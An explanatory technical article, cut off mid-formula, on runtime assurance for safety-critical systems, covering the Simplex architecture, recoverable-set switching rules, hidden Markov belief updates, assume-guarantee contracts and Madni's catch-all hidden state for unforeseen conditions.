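# Runtime assurance that combines invariant design contracts with learned probabilistic models of unknown system states

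## Runtime assurance and the states a design leaves out

Runtime assurance is the practice of checking a system while it operates and switching to a safer action when a check fails. Engineers use it in aircraft, spacecraft, cars and robots, usually because some part of the system is too complicated to prove correct beforehand. The checks often come from contracts, which are fixed statements that if one thing holds, another must follow. A contract covers only the conditions its designers thought of, but systems in operation run into others. Starting in 2014, Michael Sievers of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Azad Madni of the University of Southern California proposed keeping contracts for the part of a system that designers understand and adding a probabilistic model, trained during operation, for the rest.

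A system that has passed verification still needs monitoring in operation, because verification shows only that a model of the system meets its requirements under assumptions engineers fixed at design time. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that nobody can fully anticipate the states and interactions such systems will meet once deployed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that guarantees derived from a model stop holding when the real system departs far enough from it. Testing can't provide the missing assurance either. Commercial aviation, for example, treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only at about one in a billion flight hours, which is more hours than any test programme flies.

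Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system, which had been on the jets for less than two years, predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the component that nobody could verify, and the same arrangement works when that component is a neural network.

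### Controller, monitor, fallback

The standard arrangement for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has an untrusted controller that normally runs the system, a monitor that watches the system, a fallback controller that engineers trust to keep it safe, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. Its first purpose, narrower than safety in general, was to let engineers change control software while the system was running, without a bad update bringing the system down (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*).

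Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the items but not alter, add or delete any. A checker confirms that the output is in order, and a timer stops the program if it takes too long. If anything goes wrong, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is always sorted, whatever the fast program does, and it usually arrives quickly.

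A flight controller is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the fallback controller could still handle the state that follows the command. The system rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can stabilise. The second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which have been in use for more than 25 years.

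This approach is attractive because the safety argument no longer depends on the controller, so engineers can replace or retrain it without repeating the proof. According to Sha, they still have to verify that faults in the controller cannot corrupt the fallback, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite every fault in a given fault model. The last condition covers only the faults that someone included in the model. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that the safety case has to examine shared sensors, power, processors and memory, because a controller and a fallback that draw on the same power supply can fail together.

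The monitor needs definite conditions to check. Schierman, DeVore and Richards, working on a US Air Force programme for unmanned aircraft, took these conditions from contracts, with at least one assumption-guarantee pair at each level from the inner control loop up to mission planning.

### Switching in time

In the version of the switching rule that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the system uses a model $F$ to predict the next state, $F(x,u)$, from the current state $x$ and the controller's proposed command $u$. If $F(x,u)$ lies in the safe set, the system sends $u$. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's command.

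Runtime assurance depends on the safe set, which excludes states that violate no constraint yet but make a violation unavoidable. Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at speed $v$ from a distance $d$, with braking limited to one unit of acceleration. It can stop in time only if $v^2 \le 2d$, so two units from the wall its speed can be at most 2. A vehicle moving at speed 3 at that point hasn't hit anything, but it will crash no matter what the controller does.

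A monitor that intervenes only when it detects an unsafe state ahead can intervene too late. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show this with a three-state system in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. The fallback controller keeps the system in the first state indefinitely. The untrusted controller moves it to the second state, which is harmless in itself, but from there both controllers lead to the third, which is unsafe. A rule that checks one step ahead allows the move to the second state. A longer fixed lookahead doesn't solve the problem, because it also fails when enough intermediate states separate the second state from the third.

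The solution is to switch to the fallback at the edge of the recoverable set, a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the fallback never leaves once started inside it. If the system starts in this set, and the controller acts only when its next step stays in the set, the system will always stay there. However, this rule can block a controller that would have been safe. Miller and colleagues change one transition in their example so that the controller would return from the second state to the first by itself, but the rule still blocks it permanently.

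Needless intervention matters more in practice than it may appear to on paper, because pilots may respond by turning the system off and losing its protection. The designers of the F-16 system ranked their requirements "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that during the system's development, one pilot said a single false fly-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

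All of this assumes that the monitor knows which state the system is in and that the model contains the right states. Engineers can relax the first assumption. Miller and colleagues note that the exact state is usually unavailable, so a state estimator uses sensor data to produce a set of candidate states, and the lookahead covers all of them. The second assumption is harder to relax, for reasons that are easier to see in a smaller system than an F-16.

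### Two computers and three states

The example comes from Madni's chapter in *New Project Incubator*, by Wade, Coe and colleagues (2018), a technical report of the Systems Engineering Research Center, which the US Department of Defense funds. A prime computer and a redundant one both connect to the same sensor interface and the same actuator interface. The system works as long as the sensors work, the actuators work and at least one computer works. At design time an analyst would calculate its reliability, the probability that it gets through the mission, as

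$$R_{sys} = R_{sens}\, R_{act}\,(2R_{comp} - R_{comp}^2).$$

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one of the two computers works. If, for illustration, the sensors and actuators each work with probability 0.99 and each computer with probability 0.95, the bracketed term is 0.9975 and the whole system works with probability of about 0.978. With only one computer, the system's probability of working would be 0.931, so the spare appears to be worth its cost.

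The formula assumes that the computers fail independently, but identical computers running identical software may not. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that replication leaves a system open to correlated faults and design mistakes, which is why Simplex pairs two different controllers instead of two copies of one. In nuclear plants, the main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults present in every copy, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering. If a shared bug stopped both computers in 2 per cent of missions (again an invented figure), reliability would drop to about 0.958, and about two fifths of the second computer's benefit would be lost.

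Madni's chapter objects to something else: the calculation happens once, before the mission, and nothing the system observes afterwards can revise it. To allow revision, Madni describes the system by states. A state is a complete description of the system's condition, as far as the model distinguishes conditions at all. There are three:

- S1: everything works.
- S2: one computer has failed and the system still runs.
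- S3: the system has failed.

From S1, a computer failure leads to S2, and a failure of the sensors or actuators leads directly to S3. From S2, losing the remaining computer, the sensors or the actuators leads to S3. Repairs move the system back. A model like this is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A transition probability is the probability of moving from one state to another in one step.

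The chapter gives failure rates for these moves and sets the rate from S1 to S3 at $\lambda_2 = 1 - \lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the rate from S1 to S2. As written, this is wrong because it treats rates as probabilities. Even if they were one-step probabilities, the system would leave S1 at every step. The equation makes sense if $\lambda_1$ is the share of failures that hit a computer. Nothing later depends on the equation, and the figures below use ordinary one-step probabilities.

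Madni's chapter then takes reliability to be the probability of being in S1 or S2. (Once repair can bring the system back from S3, that sum is really the probability that the system is working at a given moment. Reliability in the strict sense asks whether it has worked without a break.)

### Updating a belief

Usually nobody can directly see whether the system is in S1, S2 or S3. The monitor instead receives observations, which each state produces with some probability. For example, a comparator might check the two computers' outputs at every step and report "agree", "disagree", or "silent" when no valid response comes back. The probability of an observation given the state is an emission probability. A Markov chain whose states can be inferred only from such observations is a hidden Markov model, and its states are hidden states.

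Every number in this table is invented for illustration.

| Current state | Next S1 | Next S2 | Next S3 | "Agree" | "Disagree" | "Silent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| S2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| S3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The belief is the probability distribution over the states, given everything observed and done so far. With no actions to choose, the update rule in *Constructing Models for Systems Resilience* (2020) reduces to

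$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s')\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s)\, b(s)}{P(o)}.$$

Here $b$ is the old belief, $b'$ the new one and $o$ the observation. The sum moves the old belief forward one step. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and dividing by $P(o)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the monitor starts with a belief of 0.90 in S1, 0.08 in S2 and 0.02 in S3. The predicted belief in S1 one step later is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.885. The same calculation gives 0.086 for S2 and 0.029 for S3.

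Now the comparator reads "disagree". Multiplying each state's probability by its emission probability for that reading gives 0.885 × 0.04 = 0.0354 for S1, 0.086 × 0.80 = 0.0688 for S2 and 0.029 × 0.15 = 0.00435 for S3. These add up to 0.10855, the probability the model gave to a disagreement. Dividing each product by this sum gives the new belief: 0.326 in S1, 0.634 in S2 and 0.040 in S3.

After one "disagree" reading, a failed computer is the most likely explanation, but the odds favor it over a false alarm by slightly less than two to one. A second "disagree" on the next step would raise the probability of S2 to about 0.94.

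The belief is the entire probability distribution, and it is useful to keep all of it. *Formal Methods in Resilient Systems Design using a Flexible Contract Approach* (Madni, Erwin and colleagues, 2018) at one point describes a belief state as the most probable state, which discards most of what the calculation produced. The most probable state is S2 after either one disagreement or two, but an operator deciding whether to send out a repair crew would want to know how many there had been.

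### Three kinds of ignorance

The update deals with one kind of ignorance, which is not knowing which of the listed states the system is in. This is the easier case because the candidate states are known, their probabilities are correct, and further observations tend to identify the actual state.

The model's probabilities may also be wrong. If the comparator gives a false "disagree" in S1 with probability 0.20, rather than the 0.04 its designers assumed, the first update gives a belief of about 0.71 in S1 and 0.28 in S2. The same observation now makes S1, where nothing is wrong, the most likely state. Enough data can correct an error like this, but the entries that matter most for safety describe rare events. At 0.01 per step, the jump from S1 to S3 would occur once on average in a hundred steps spent in S1, and quite possibly not at all.

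The third kind is not having listed the state. This would happen if the shared software bug from the earlier example left both computers running but made them compute the same wrong command. The comparator would then read "agree". Starting from the same belief as before, the update would raise the probability of S1, everything working, from 0.885 to 0.988, and each further step with the bug in place would keep it high.

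The arithmetic is correct. Beliefs over S1 to S3 must add up to one, so a condition outside the list gets a probability of exactly zero, and the evidence it produces counts toward whichever listed state resembles it most. If the system keeps producing observations that are improbable under every listed state, the denominator $P(o)$ stays small, and an engineer may suspect that the list is too short. Here the observation was "agree", which the model had given a probability of 0.85, so the denominator gives no such warning.

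The bug could be classed under S3, since a system that issues wrong commands has failed. But S3 in the table produces "agree" only 5 per cent of the time, so the belief would not move to S3, and the problem would then be a wrong emission probability rather than a missing state. The boundary between these two kinds of ignorance depends on how coarsely someone listed the states, though I would not say the distinction disappears.

 

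A doubtful probability still differs in practice from a missing state, because engineers know what to measure to check the probability but don't know what to measure to find the state.

The literature on the proposal does not always distinguish unobservable states from unknown ones. Madni's chapter describes its model as accommodating "observable, unobservable, and unknown states". The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is roughly a hidden Markov model with actions and rewards added. A POMDP is built to handle unobservable states, but it handles unknown states no better than the table above does, because it also starts from a list of states. Madni therefore adds a catch-all state, labelled H1, that stands for whatever the designers left out.

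### Where the proposal came from

The combination dates from a conference paper by Sievers and Madni (2014), *A flexible contracts approach to system resiliency*. It distinguished invariant assertions, which engineers know in advance and fix, from flexible ones, which the system learns during operation, and it used hidden Markov models for the flexible part. Conference papers on spacecraft swarms followed in 2016 and 2017, and the 2017 paper dealt with swarms in which one member has become untrustworthy. By 2018 POMDPs had replaced plain hidden Markov models, so the same construct could also choose actions. Madni and colleagues applied it that year to swarms of quadcopter drones, and slides by Madni (2018) listed networks of self-driving cars as another use. Over this period the name changed from flexible contract to resilience contract. The invariant part changed much less and is still an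 ordinary engineering contract, which pairs an assumption with a guarantee.

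## Invariant contracts and what they do not cover

An invariant contract is a pair $C = (A, G)$, where $A$ is an assumption about a component's environment and $G$ is a guarantee that the component must meet whenever $A$ holds. Similarly, a chip maker's datasheet guarantees a certain speed only within a stated range of temperatures and voltages.

### Contracts as sets of behaviours

The standard account of the theory is *Contracts for System Design*, a monograph by Benveniste, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues (2018). *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) is a shorter account that starts from the set of all behaviours. A behaviour is one possible history of every variable in the model, for example a car's speed, its sensor readings and the visibility over a whole drive. $A$ and $G$ are sets of behaviours. A component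 is the set of behaviours it can display, and connecting two components leaves only the behaviours that both allow.

An environment $E$ satisfies the contract if $E \subseteq A$. An implementation $M$ satisfies it if $M \cap A \subseteq G$, meaning that every behaviour of $M$ that falls under the assumption also meets the guarantee. Behaviours outside $A$ do not affect whether an implementation satisfies the contract, so replacing $G$ with $G \cup \neg A$ leaves the set of satisfying implementations unchanged. The resulting contract is called saturated, and the definitions that follow assume saturated contracts.

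Nuzzo (2021), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, calls a contract compatible if some environment could satisfy its assumptions ($A$ is not empty) and consistent if some implementation could satisfy its guarantees ($G$ is not empty). A contract $C_1$ can replace $C_2$ if it refines $C_2$, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less ($A_2 \subseteq A_1$ and $G_1 \subseteq G_2$). For example, a contract for an automatic brake that works in 30 metres of visibility and stops two metres short of an obstacle refines a contract for one that needs 50 metres and stops one metre short.

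Composition gives the contract $(A, G)$ of two connected components:

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg G.$$

The combined contract's guarantee is both components' guarantees together. Its assumption contains the behaviours that satisfy both components' assumptions, plus every behaviour in which a component breaks its guarantee. The second group is included because one component's guarantee may satisfy the other's assumption, so the environment doesn't have to. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that the assembled system satisfies when each component meets its own.

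Take a car with a distance sensor and an automatic brake (all the numbers are invented). Let $v$ be the visibility, $e$ the sensor's error and $g$ the gap left when the car stops, all in metres.

- Sensor: assume $v \ge 50$, guarantee $e \le 2$.
- Brake: assume $e \le 3$, guarantee $g \ge 1$.

The sensor breaks its guarantee if $v \ge 50$ and $e > 2$. The brake breaks its guarantee if $e \le 3$ and $g < 1$. Putting these into the formula gives the composite assumption

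$$(v \ge 50 \wedge e \le 3)\;\vee\;(v \ge 50 \wedge e > 2)\;\vee\;(e \le 3 \wedge g < 1).$$

Every possible error satisfies $e \le 3$ or $e > 2$, so the first two brackets simplify to $v \ge 50$. The remaining bracket describes a brake that fails despite a good reading. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a software tool for these calculations, calls such pieces failure terms and drops them after using them in the simplification. The resulting contract is that the car stops at least a metre short if visibility is at least 50 metres. The sensor's error no longer appears in the assumption because it is now internal to the car.

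Suppose the brake is replaced with one that assumes $e \le 1$. The sensor's contract allows an error of 1.5 metres at any visibility level, but this error violates the brake's assumption, so the brake's contract no longer guarantees anything about its behaviour. If the composite assumption can mention only visibility, no visibility level satisfies it, and the two parts are incompatible. An engineer can find this out before buying either part.

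The algebra also includes an operation called the quotient. Given the contracts for the whole car and the original brake, it yields the loosest contract for the missing sensor, here $e \le 3$ whenever $v \ge 50$. This is useful when the missing part is a neural network for perception, because such networks learn from labelled data with no formal requirements (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*). In a keynote, *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu (2024) described a related method that replaces the network with a worst-case or probabilistic abstraction, derives what the outputs must satisfy for the whole system to be safe, and monitors the outputs against that specification.

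### From a contract to a runtime check

Wade and colleagues include two invariant contracts for a swarm of drones, in Madni's chapter. One is "At the next instant, if obstacle ahead, then turn left". The other tells the drone to continue on its path if there is no obstacle. The chapter describes them as linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of moments. Read literally, each puts the obstacle and the response at the same instant and applies only once. The intended meaning is presumably

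$$\Box(\text{obstacle} \rightarrow \bigcirc\, \text{left}), \qquad \Box(\neg\text{obstacle} \rightarrow \bigcirc\, \text{straight}),$$

where $\Box$ means "at every step" and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step".

A monitor for these two rules only has to store whether there was an obstacle at the previous step. Suppose the sensor reads clear, obstacle, obstacle, clear over four steps, and the drone flies straight, straight, left, straight. At step 2 the drone should fly straight, because step 1 was clear, and it does. At step 3 it should turn left, because of the obstacle at step 2, and it does. At step 4 it should turn left again, because of the obstacle at step 3, but it flies straight, and the monitor reports a violation. By then the drone has already made the wrong move, so for runtime assurance the monitor should check each proposed command before the drone executes it.

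Some guarantees can't be turned into runtime checks. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to contracts about time. In its emergency-braking example, the car's supervisor guarantees that the car moves infinitely often. No finite record can contradict this guarantee, because the car could still move after the record ends. An engineer who wants a monitor has to replace the guarantee with a deadline for the car to move.

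The same example shows how easily an assumption can be too weak. Narter and colleagues adapted it from a case study that assumed urgent traffic conditions and warning conditions would each keep clearing. Both assumptions can hold while the two conditions alternate forever, so that the car never moves. They therefore assume that both conditions are clear at the same moment, infinitely often.

The drone rules do not state their real assumptions, which are that the sensor reading is correct, that the space to the left is free, and that a drone can complete a turn in one step. "Obstacle ahead" is a trigger, though it looks like an assumption. The sensor reads either obstacle or clear, so the two rules together cover every reading.

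### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

Collins Aerospace used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform to test contracts and monitors around a neural network that helps keep an aircraft on a taxiway. The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The network estimates the centre line's position from camera images, and the steering relies on that estimate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) gives the system's requirements: the aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway, and it should make as few unnecessary stops on the runway as possible.

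The engineers wrote assume-guarantee contracts for the architecture and verified them with AGREE, a tool that checks a system model against the contracts of its components. They could not verify the network. Cofer wanted an architecture that would stay safe even if the network behaved unexpectedly.

Three monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and none of them uses the network:

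- The preferred one integrates GPS velocity.
- A conventional vision algorithm detects the painted line. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- When both are out, an inertial monitor integrates acceleration, starting from the last good estimate.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then uses the aircraft's current position and the position where it would come to rest to command it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Another monitor compares the camera images with the network's training data, which helps the system recover after a temporary slowdown or stop. The engineers synthesised the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of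 correctness.

To cause unsafe behaviour, the engineers trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. With the runtime assurance architecture in place, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In a noon test of a network trained on afternoon images, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft because of its predicted distance from the centre line.

These are demonstrations, and Cofer gives no count of runs, missed excursions or needless stops. The engineers also planted the defect themselves. Still, the demonstrations show that for this kind of protection, engineers have to foresee the harm (leaving the taxiway) but not every cause of it. The network depended on the unwritten and false assumption that the light would resemble the light in its training images. The GPS monitor could catch the consequences without a model of sunlight, because it measures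 the aircraft's position and GPS doesn't depend on the time of day.

### When the assumption is false

If $A$ is false, the contract is satisfied whatever the system does. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and it follows from the condition $M \cap A \subseteq G$, which restricts nothing outside $A$. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021), which checks the theory with the proof assistant Coq, defines a state as satisfying a contract if it lies outside $A$ or inside $G$. Suppose fog cuts visibility to 30 metres, making $A$ false. The car's distance sensor then satisfies its contract with an error of zero, with an error of 40 metres, or with no output at all. A monitor that only evaluates "if $A$, then $G$" reports no violation in any of these cases.

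Kastenbaum and colleagues do define a separate relation for whether an environment provides what the contract assumes, and a foggy environment fails it. At design time, an engineer can use this relation to avoid putting the sensor in such an environment. In operation, the system checks it only if someone has built a monitor for $A$ as well as one for the contract. The drone rules illustrate three ways a contract can leave a system unprotected even with both monitors.

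A false assumption is easiest to deal with when the monitor detects it. If the obstacle sensor stops responding, the monitor can detect that neither "obstacle" nor "clear" is available. The two rules don't specify what the drone should do next, but the detection can at least trigger some other response.

An assumption can also be false without any sensor showing it. If a thin cable hangs across the drone's path but the sensor reads clear, the drone flies straight ahead, as the rule requires, and the monitor detects no violation of the assumption or the guarantee. A different kind of sensor might help, but more readings from the same one won't, for the same reason that more "agree" readings didn't help with the software bug shared by the two computers.

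Harm can also occur when everything in the contract is true, because the specification is wrong. For example, a drone may correctly detect an obstacle, turn left as required, and hit a second obstacle on the left. A monitor built from this contract would detect no violation, even with perfect sensors.

Engineers can move a case from one of these categories to another. For example, if they add "the left side is clear" to the assumption, the collision on the left becomes a case of a false assumption, which a side-facing sensor could detect. Engineers usually repair a wrong specification this way, but they first have to notice the missing condition.

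### Counting the gaps in a seatbelt warning

One way to notice missing conditions is to enumerate them. In *What We Know We Do Not Know*, Ebrahimi, Hänninen and colleagues turn safety documents, which may be incomplete or contradict one another, into a knowledge graph, a network of stated facts. They then fill in the missing facts in every feasible way, whereas ordinary validation treats a missing fact as unknown and so finds no hazard there. Each completion becomes a state in a Kripke structure, a graph whose nodes list what is true in them. Finally, they compare two classifications of the states, one based on the documented safety properties and the other on separate criteria for latent hazards.

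As a toy example of the count, consider three yes-or-no facts about a car seat: someone is sitting in it, the buckle switch is closed, and the belt lies across the occupant. Three of the eight combinations are impossible, because the belt can't lie across an occupant if the seat is empty or the buckle is open. Suppose the documentation covers only the seat and the switch, and its rule classifies a state as unsafe only if the seat is occupied and the switch is open. Four of the five feasible states then count as safe, including one in which the passenger has buckled the belt behind their back. That state is the gap, and it makes up one in four of the states classified as safe, or one in five of all feasible states.

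Ebrahimi and colleagues found a gap of 40.9 per cent for their simplified seatbelt warning system, which they trace to two causes. One is sensor–actuator conflation, in which the documents do not separate what a sensor reports from what an actuator does. The other is safety properties that the system cannot observe, of which the belt behind the back would be an example.

The percentage gives every state equal weight, whether it occurs once in a million drives or every morning, so it is not a probability of harm. It also depends on how finely the model divides the facts into states. Nine states out of 22 would give 40.9 per cent, so the model may be small. The result does show that a system can agree with its documentation in a state and still be hazardous there, and that this was common even in a system as simple as a seatbelt warning.

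*When Repair Is Not Enough*, a companion paper from the same group, looks for the smallest changes that would remove the hazards, and separates causes the system can act on from causes that lie with the occupant. If no change to the model satisfies the safety properties, the procedure passes the decision to a safety engineer, a designer or a user. As the original paper's title suggests, the method finds only known unknowns, meaning facts that somebody can name but that the documents leave open. If nobody thinks of the belt's position as a fact, no enumeration will include it.

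### The argument against fixed contracts

Madni's chapter in Wade and colleagues states that invariant contracts are "not well-matched" with unexpected disruptions, and lists unpredictable environments, internal faults, prolonged use and undiscovered interactions as sources of them. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. A contract restricts a system only while its assumption holds.
2. Designers write assumptions from the conditions they can foresee.
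3. Systems in operation meet conditions that nobody foresaw.
4. An unforeseen condition makes the assumption false.
5. So in an unforeseen condition the contract restricts nothing, and something other than a fixed contract has to determine what the system does.

By definition, a contract guarantees nothing when its assumption does not hold. Most engineers would agree that designers write down the conditions they can foresee, and that unexpected ones arise in operation.

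An unforeseen condition often leaves a contract's assumption true, so the guarantee still applies. For example, visibility may be at least 50 metres in many situations that no designer imagined, and the sensor must still keep its error below two metres in all of them. Assumptions that describe a measurable quantity apply in far more situations than assumptions that list scenarios. Harm may still follow in an unforeseen condition where both the assumption and the guarantee hold, as it did for the drone that turned left into a second obstacle. In that case the contract applies but specifies the wrong thing, which needs a different remedy.

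The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because even if this contract does not cover the case, another fixed contract might.

### Falling back whenever the assumption is unconfirmed

The strongest reply builds on that last point. Designers can write a contract that requires the fallback whenever the monitor fails to confirm $A$. Let $c$ be a signal that is true only when the monitor has confirmed the assumption. The added rule is

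$$\Box(\neg c \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{fallback}).$$

This is an ordinary invariant contract that needs no training. It covers conditions that nobody listed because designers describe normal operation, and the system uses the fallback whenever it cannot confirm that operation is normal. For the drone, this means adding a third rule that it stops and hovers if the sensor gives no valid reading. *Contracts of Reactivity*, by Phan-Minh and Murray, takes a similar approach, building a formal contract theory around reacting to failures and simulating an implementation.

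The safety argument has two cases. If $c$ is true, then $A$ holds and the normal guarantee applies. If $c$ is false, the fallback takes over and keeps the system safe. For this to work, the monitor must never confirm a false assumption, and the fallback must work from whatever state the system is in when the fallback starts. The reply is strong because neither condition depends on a particular disruption.

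This reply fully addresses the case in which the assumption is false and the monitor detects it. It helps with undetected violations only to the extent that the test for confirming the assumption is strict. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes one strict test. Its network outputs an uncertainty estimate with every runway feature it detects, and the system then applies an integrity check, adapted from GPS receivers, that compares redundant measurements to find inconsistencies. (The discussion of guarantees for learned models covers how much confidence in an assumption such a check can justify and how to write contracts with probabilities in them.) The reply doesn't help when the specification is wrong, because the monitor correctly confirms $A$ and the system continues as specified.

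### What the reply costs

Switching to the fallback whenever the monitor does not confirm the assumption reduces availability, the share of time in which the system does its job. Suppose the assumption holds 99 per cent of the time, and the monitor confirms it 98 per cent of the time when it holds and never when it does not. The system then spends about 3 per cent of its time in the fallback, and the assumption holds for about two thirds of that time.

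Real systems depend on many assumptions. If ten of them all hold, and the monitor confirms each one independently 98 per cent of the time, it confirms all ten only about 82 per cent of the time. A delivery drone that hovers for 18 per cent of its flight in perfect conditions won't stay in service long, and its operators will be tempted to loosen the checks or switch them off, as the designers of the F-16 system feared pilots would. Designing the system to avoid these stops can be wasteful. Nuzzo observes that contract frameworks handle uncertainty poorly and so often lead to over-design, with components built for a worst case that seldom occurs.

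The Collins aircraft has a slow command that sacrifices only some performance, and three position monitors that can substitute for one another. If each monitor were unavailable 2 per cent of the time, independently, all three would be unavailable together eight times in a million. But each additional monitor could also wrongly confirm an assumption. The selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence, so it could pick one that is wrong.

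### When no fallback is safe

NASA's *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* applies runtime assurance to the flight and propulsion control of a proposed vertical-takeoff aircraft. Unlike a taxiing aircraft, which can stop, an aircraft in the air has no equivalent of the halt command. It might hover, but hovering requires working flight control, which is what the monitor is there to check.

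Cofer ran into a version of this problem in the next phase of the Collins work, on collision avoidance. The fallback there is a simpler avoidance function meant to keep the required separation from other aircraft, given assumptions about how the traffic behaves. The fallback therefore has its own contract and assumptions, and the rule "fall back whenever unsure" applies to it too. This chain of fallbacks ends only if engineers find an action whose assumption they can always confirm, or one that is safe without any assumption. Parking a ground robot may come close. For an aircraft late in its take-off run, with too little runway left to stop and not yet enough speed to climb, it's doubtful that any such action exists. Cofer also raises a broader doubt about whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

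A disruption that triggers the fallback may also disable it. In the braking example, a vehicle two units from the wall and moving at a speed of 2 could just stop in time with one unit of deceleration. If unexpected ice halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs four units of distance to stop. Even if the monitor detects the change immediately and triggers the brakes, the vehicle will hit the wall, because the ice has already shrunk the recoverable set and left the vehicle outside it.

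In a situation like that, every available action is risky, so the system should choose the least bad one. Designers can fix an order of preference in advance, such as braking first and swerving second, but the right order may depend on whether the problem is ice, a failed brake or a faulty speed reading. Weighing those possibilities requires probabilities, which an invariant contract doesn't contain. The case for adding a learned model is strongest here, but adding one doesn't settle what the system should do when the model's estimates support one action and a contract requires another. Flexible contracts have to resolve that conflict.

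## Hidden states for conditions nobody designed for

When a contract's assumption fails and no fallback is safe, the best action depends on what has gone wrong. A probabilistic model can help identify the condition only if it is on the model's list of states. Madni's chapter in Wade and colleagues therefore adds a catch-all state, H1, to states S1, S2 and S3 for the two-computer system.

### H1 in the two-computer system

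The chapter names rates for three new transitions: from S1 (everything works) to H1, from H1 to S2 (one computer has failed), and from H1 to S3 (the system has failed). It names no rate for a return from H1 to S1, although its operating rules allow that recovery.

After training, the monitor finds the most probable state at each step, and the system takes the action with the highest reward for that state. The rules are:

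- S1: continue.
- S2: continue, and request a repair of the failed computer.
- S3: request an emergency repair.
- H1: keep monitoring for a set period. If the system moves to S1, S2 or S3, follow the rule for that state. If it is still in H1 when the period ends, call maintenance staff to investigate.

If the staff decide that H1 is "good", engineers update the state diagram and the actions. Otherwise, the action for H1 becomes "schedule repair". The model therefore only has to detect an unfamiliar condition, which people then identify.

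The waiting period filters out short disturbances. Suppose the system stays in H1 from one step to the next with probability 0.9, an invented figure like the others for this system. With a wait of 20 steps, the staff investigate only 12 per cent of visits to H1, because the rest have ended by then. With a wait of five steps, they would investigate 59 per cent. However, a longer wait also lets a real fault run for longer before anyone looks at it.

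Relabelling H1 as good is risky because H1 collects every unlisted condition, but the staff inspect only one of them. Suppose they find that a replacement sensor formats its messages slightly differently, which is harmless, and engineers change the action for H1 to "continue". The system will also assign the next unlisted condition to H1 and continue, whether or not that condition is harmless. A safer update gives the inspected condition its own state and keeps H1, with its original action, for everything else. The chapter's rule permits this update but doesn't require it.

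If two or more states tie for the highest probability, the system can collect more observations and retrain the model, perhaps with new states, while it schedules a maintenance check. Or it can assume the worst of the tied states and act on that. Calculated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so an engineer would have to decide how close counts as a tie.

### Learning by counting

Madni's chapter describes learning transition probabilities from how often the system enters a hidden state, and emission probabilities from what the monitor observes there. If 10 out of 10,000 steps from S1 led to H1, the estimated transition probability is 0.001. If the system spent 100 steps in H1 and gave a strange reading on 10 of them, the estimated emission probability of that reading is 0.1.

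Nobody can count visits to a hidden state directly, though. The standard way round this is the Baum-Welch algorithm, a form of a general method called expectation-maximisation. It goes through the record using the current probabilities and gives each possible transition a fractional count. A step with a 30 per cent chance of having been a move from S1 to H1 adds 0.3 to the count for that move. The new estimate is

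$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{\sum_t \xi_t(i,j)}{\sum_t \gamma_t(i)},$$

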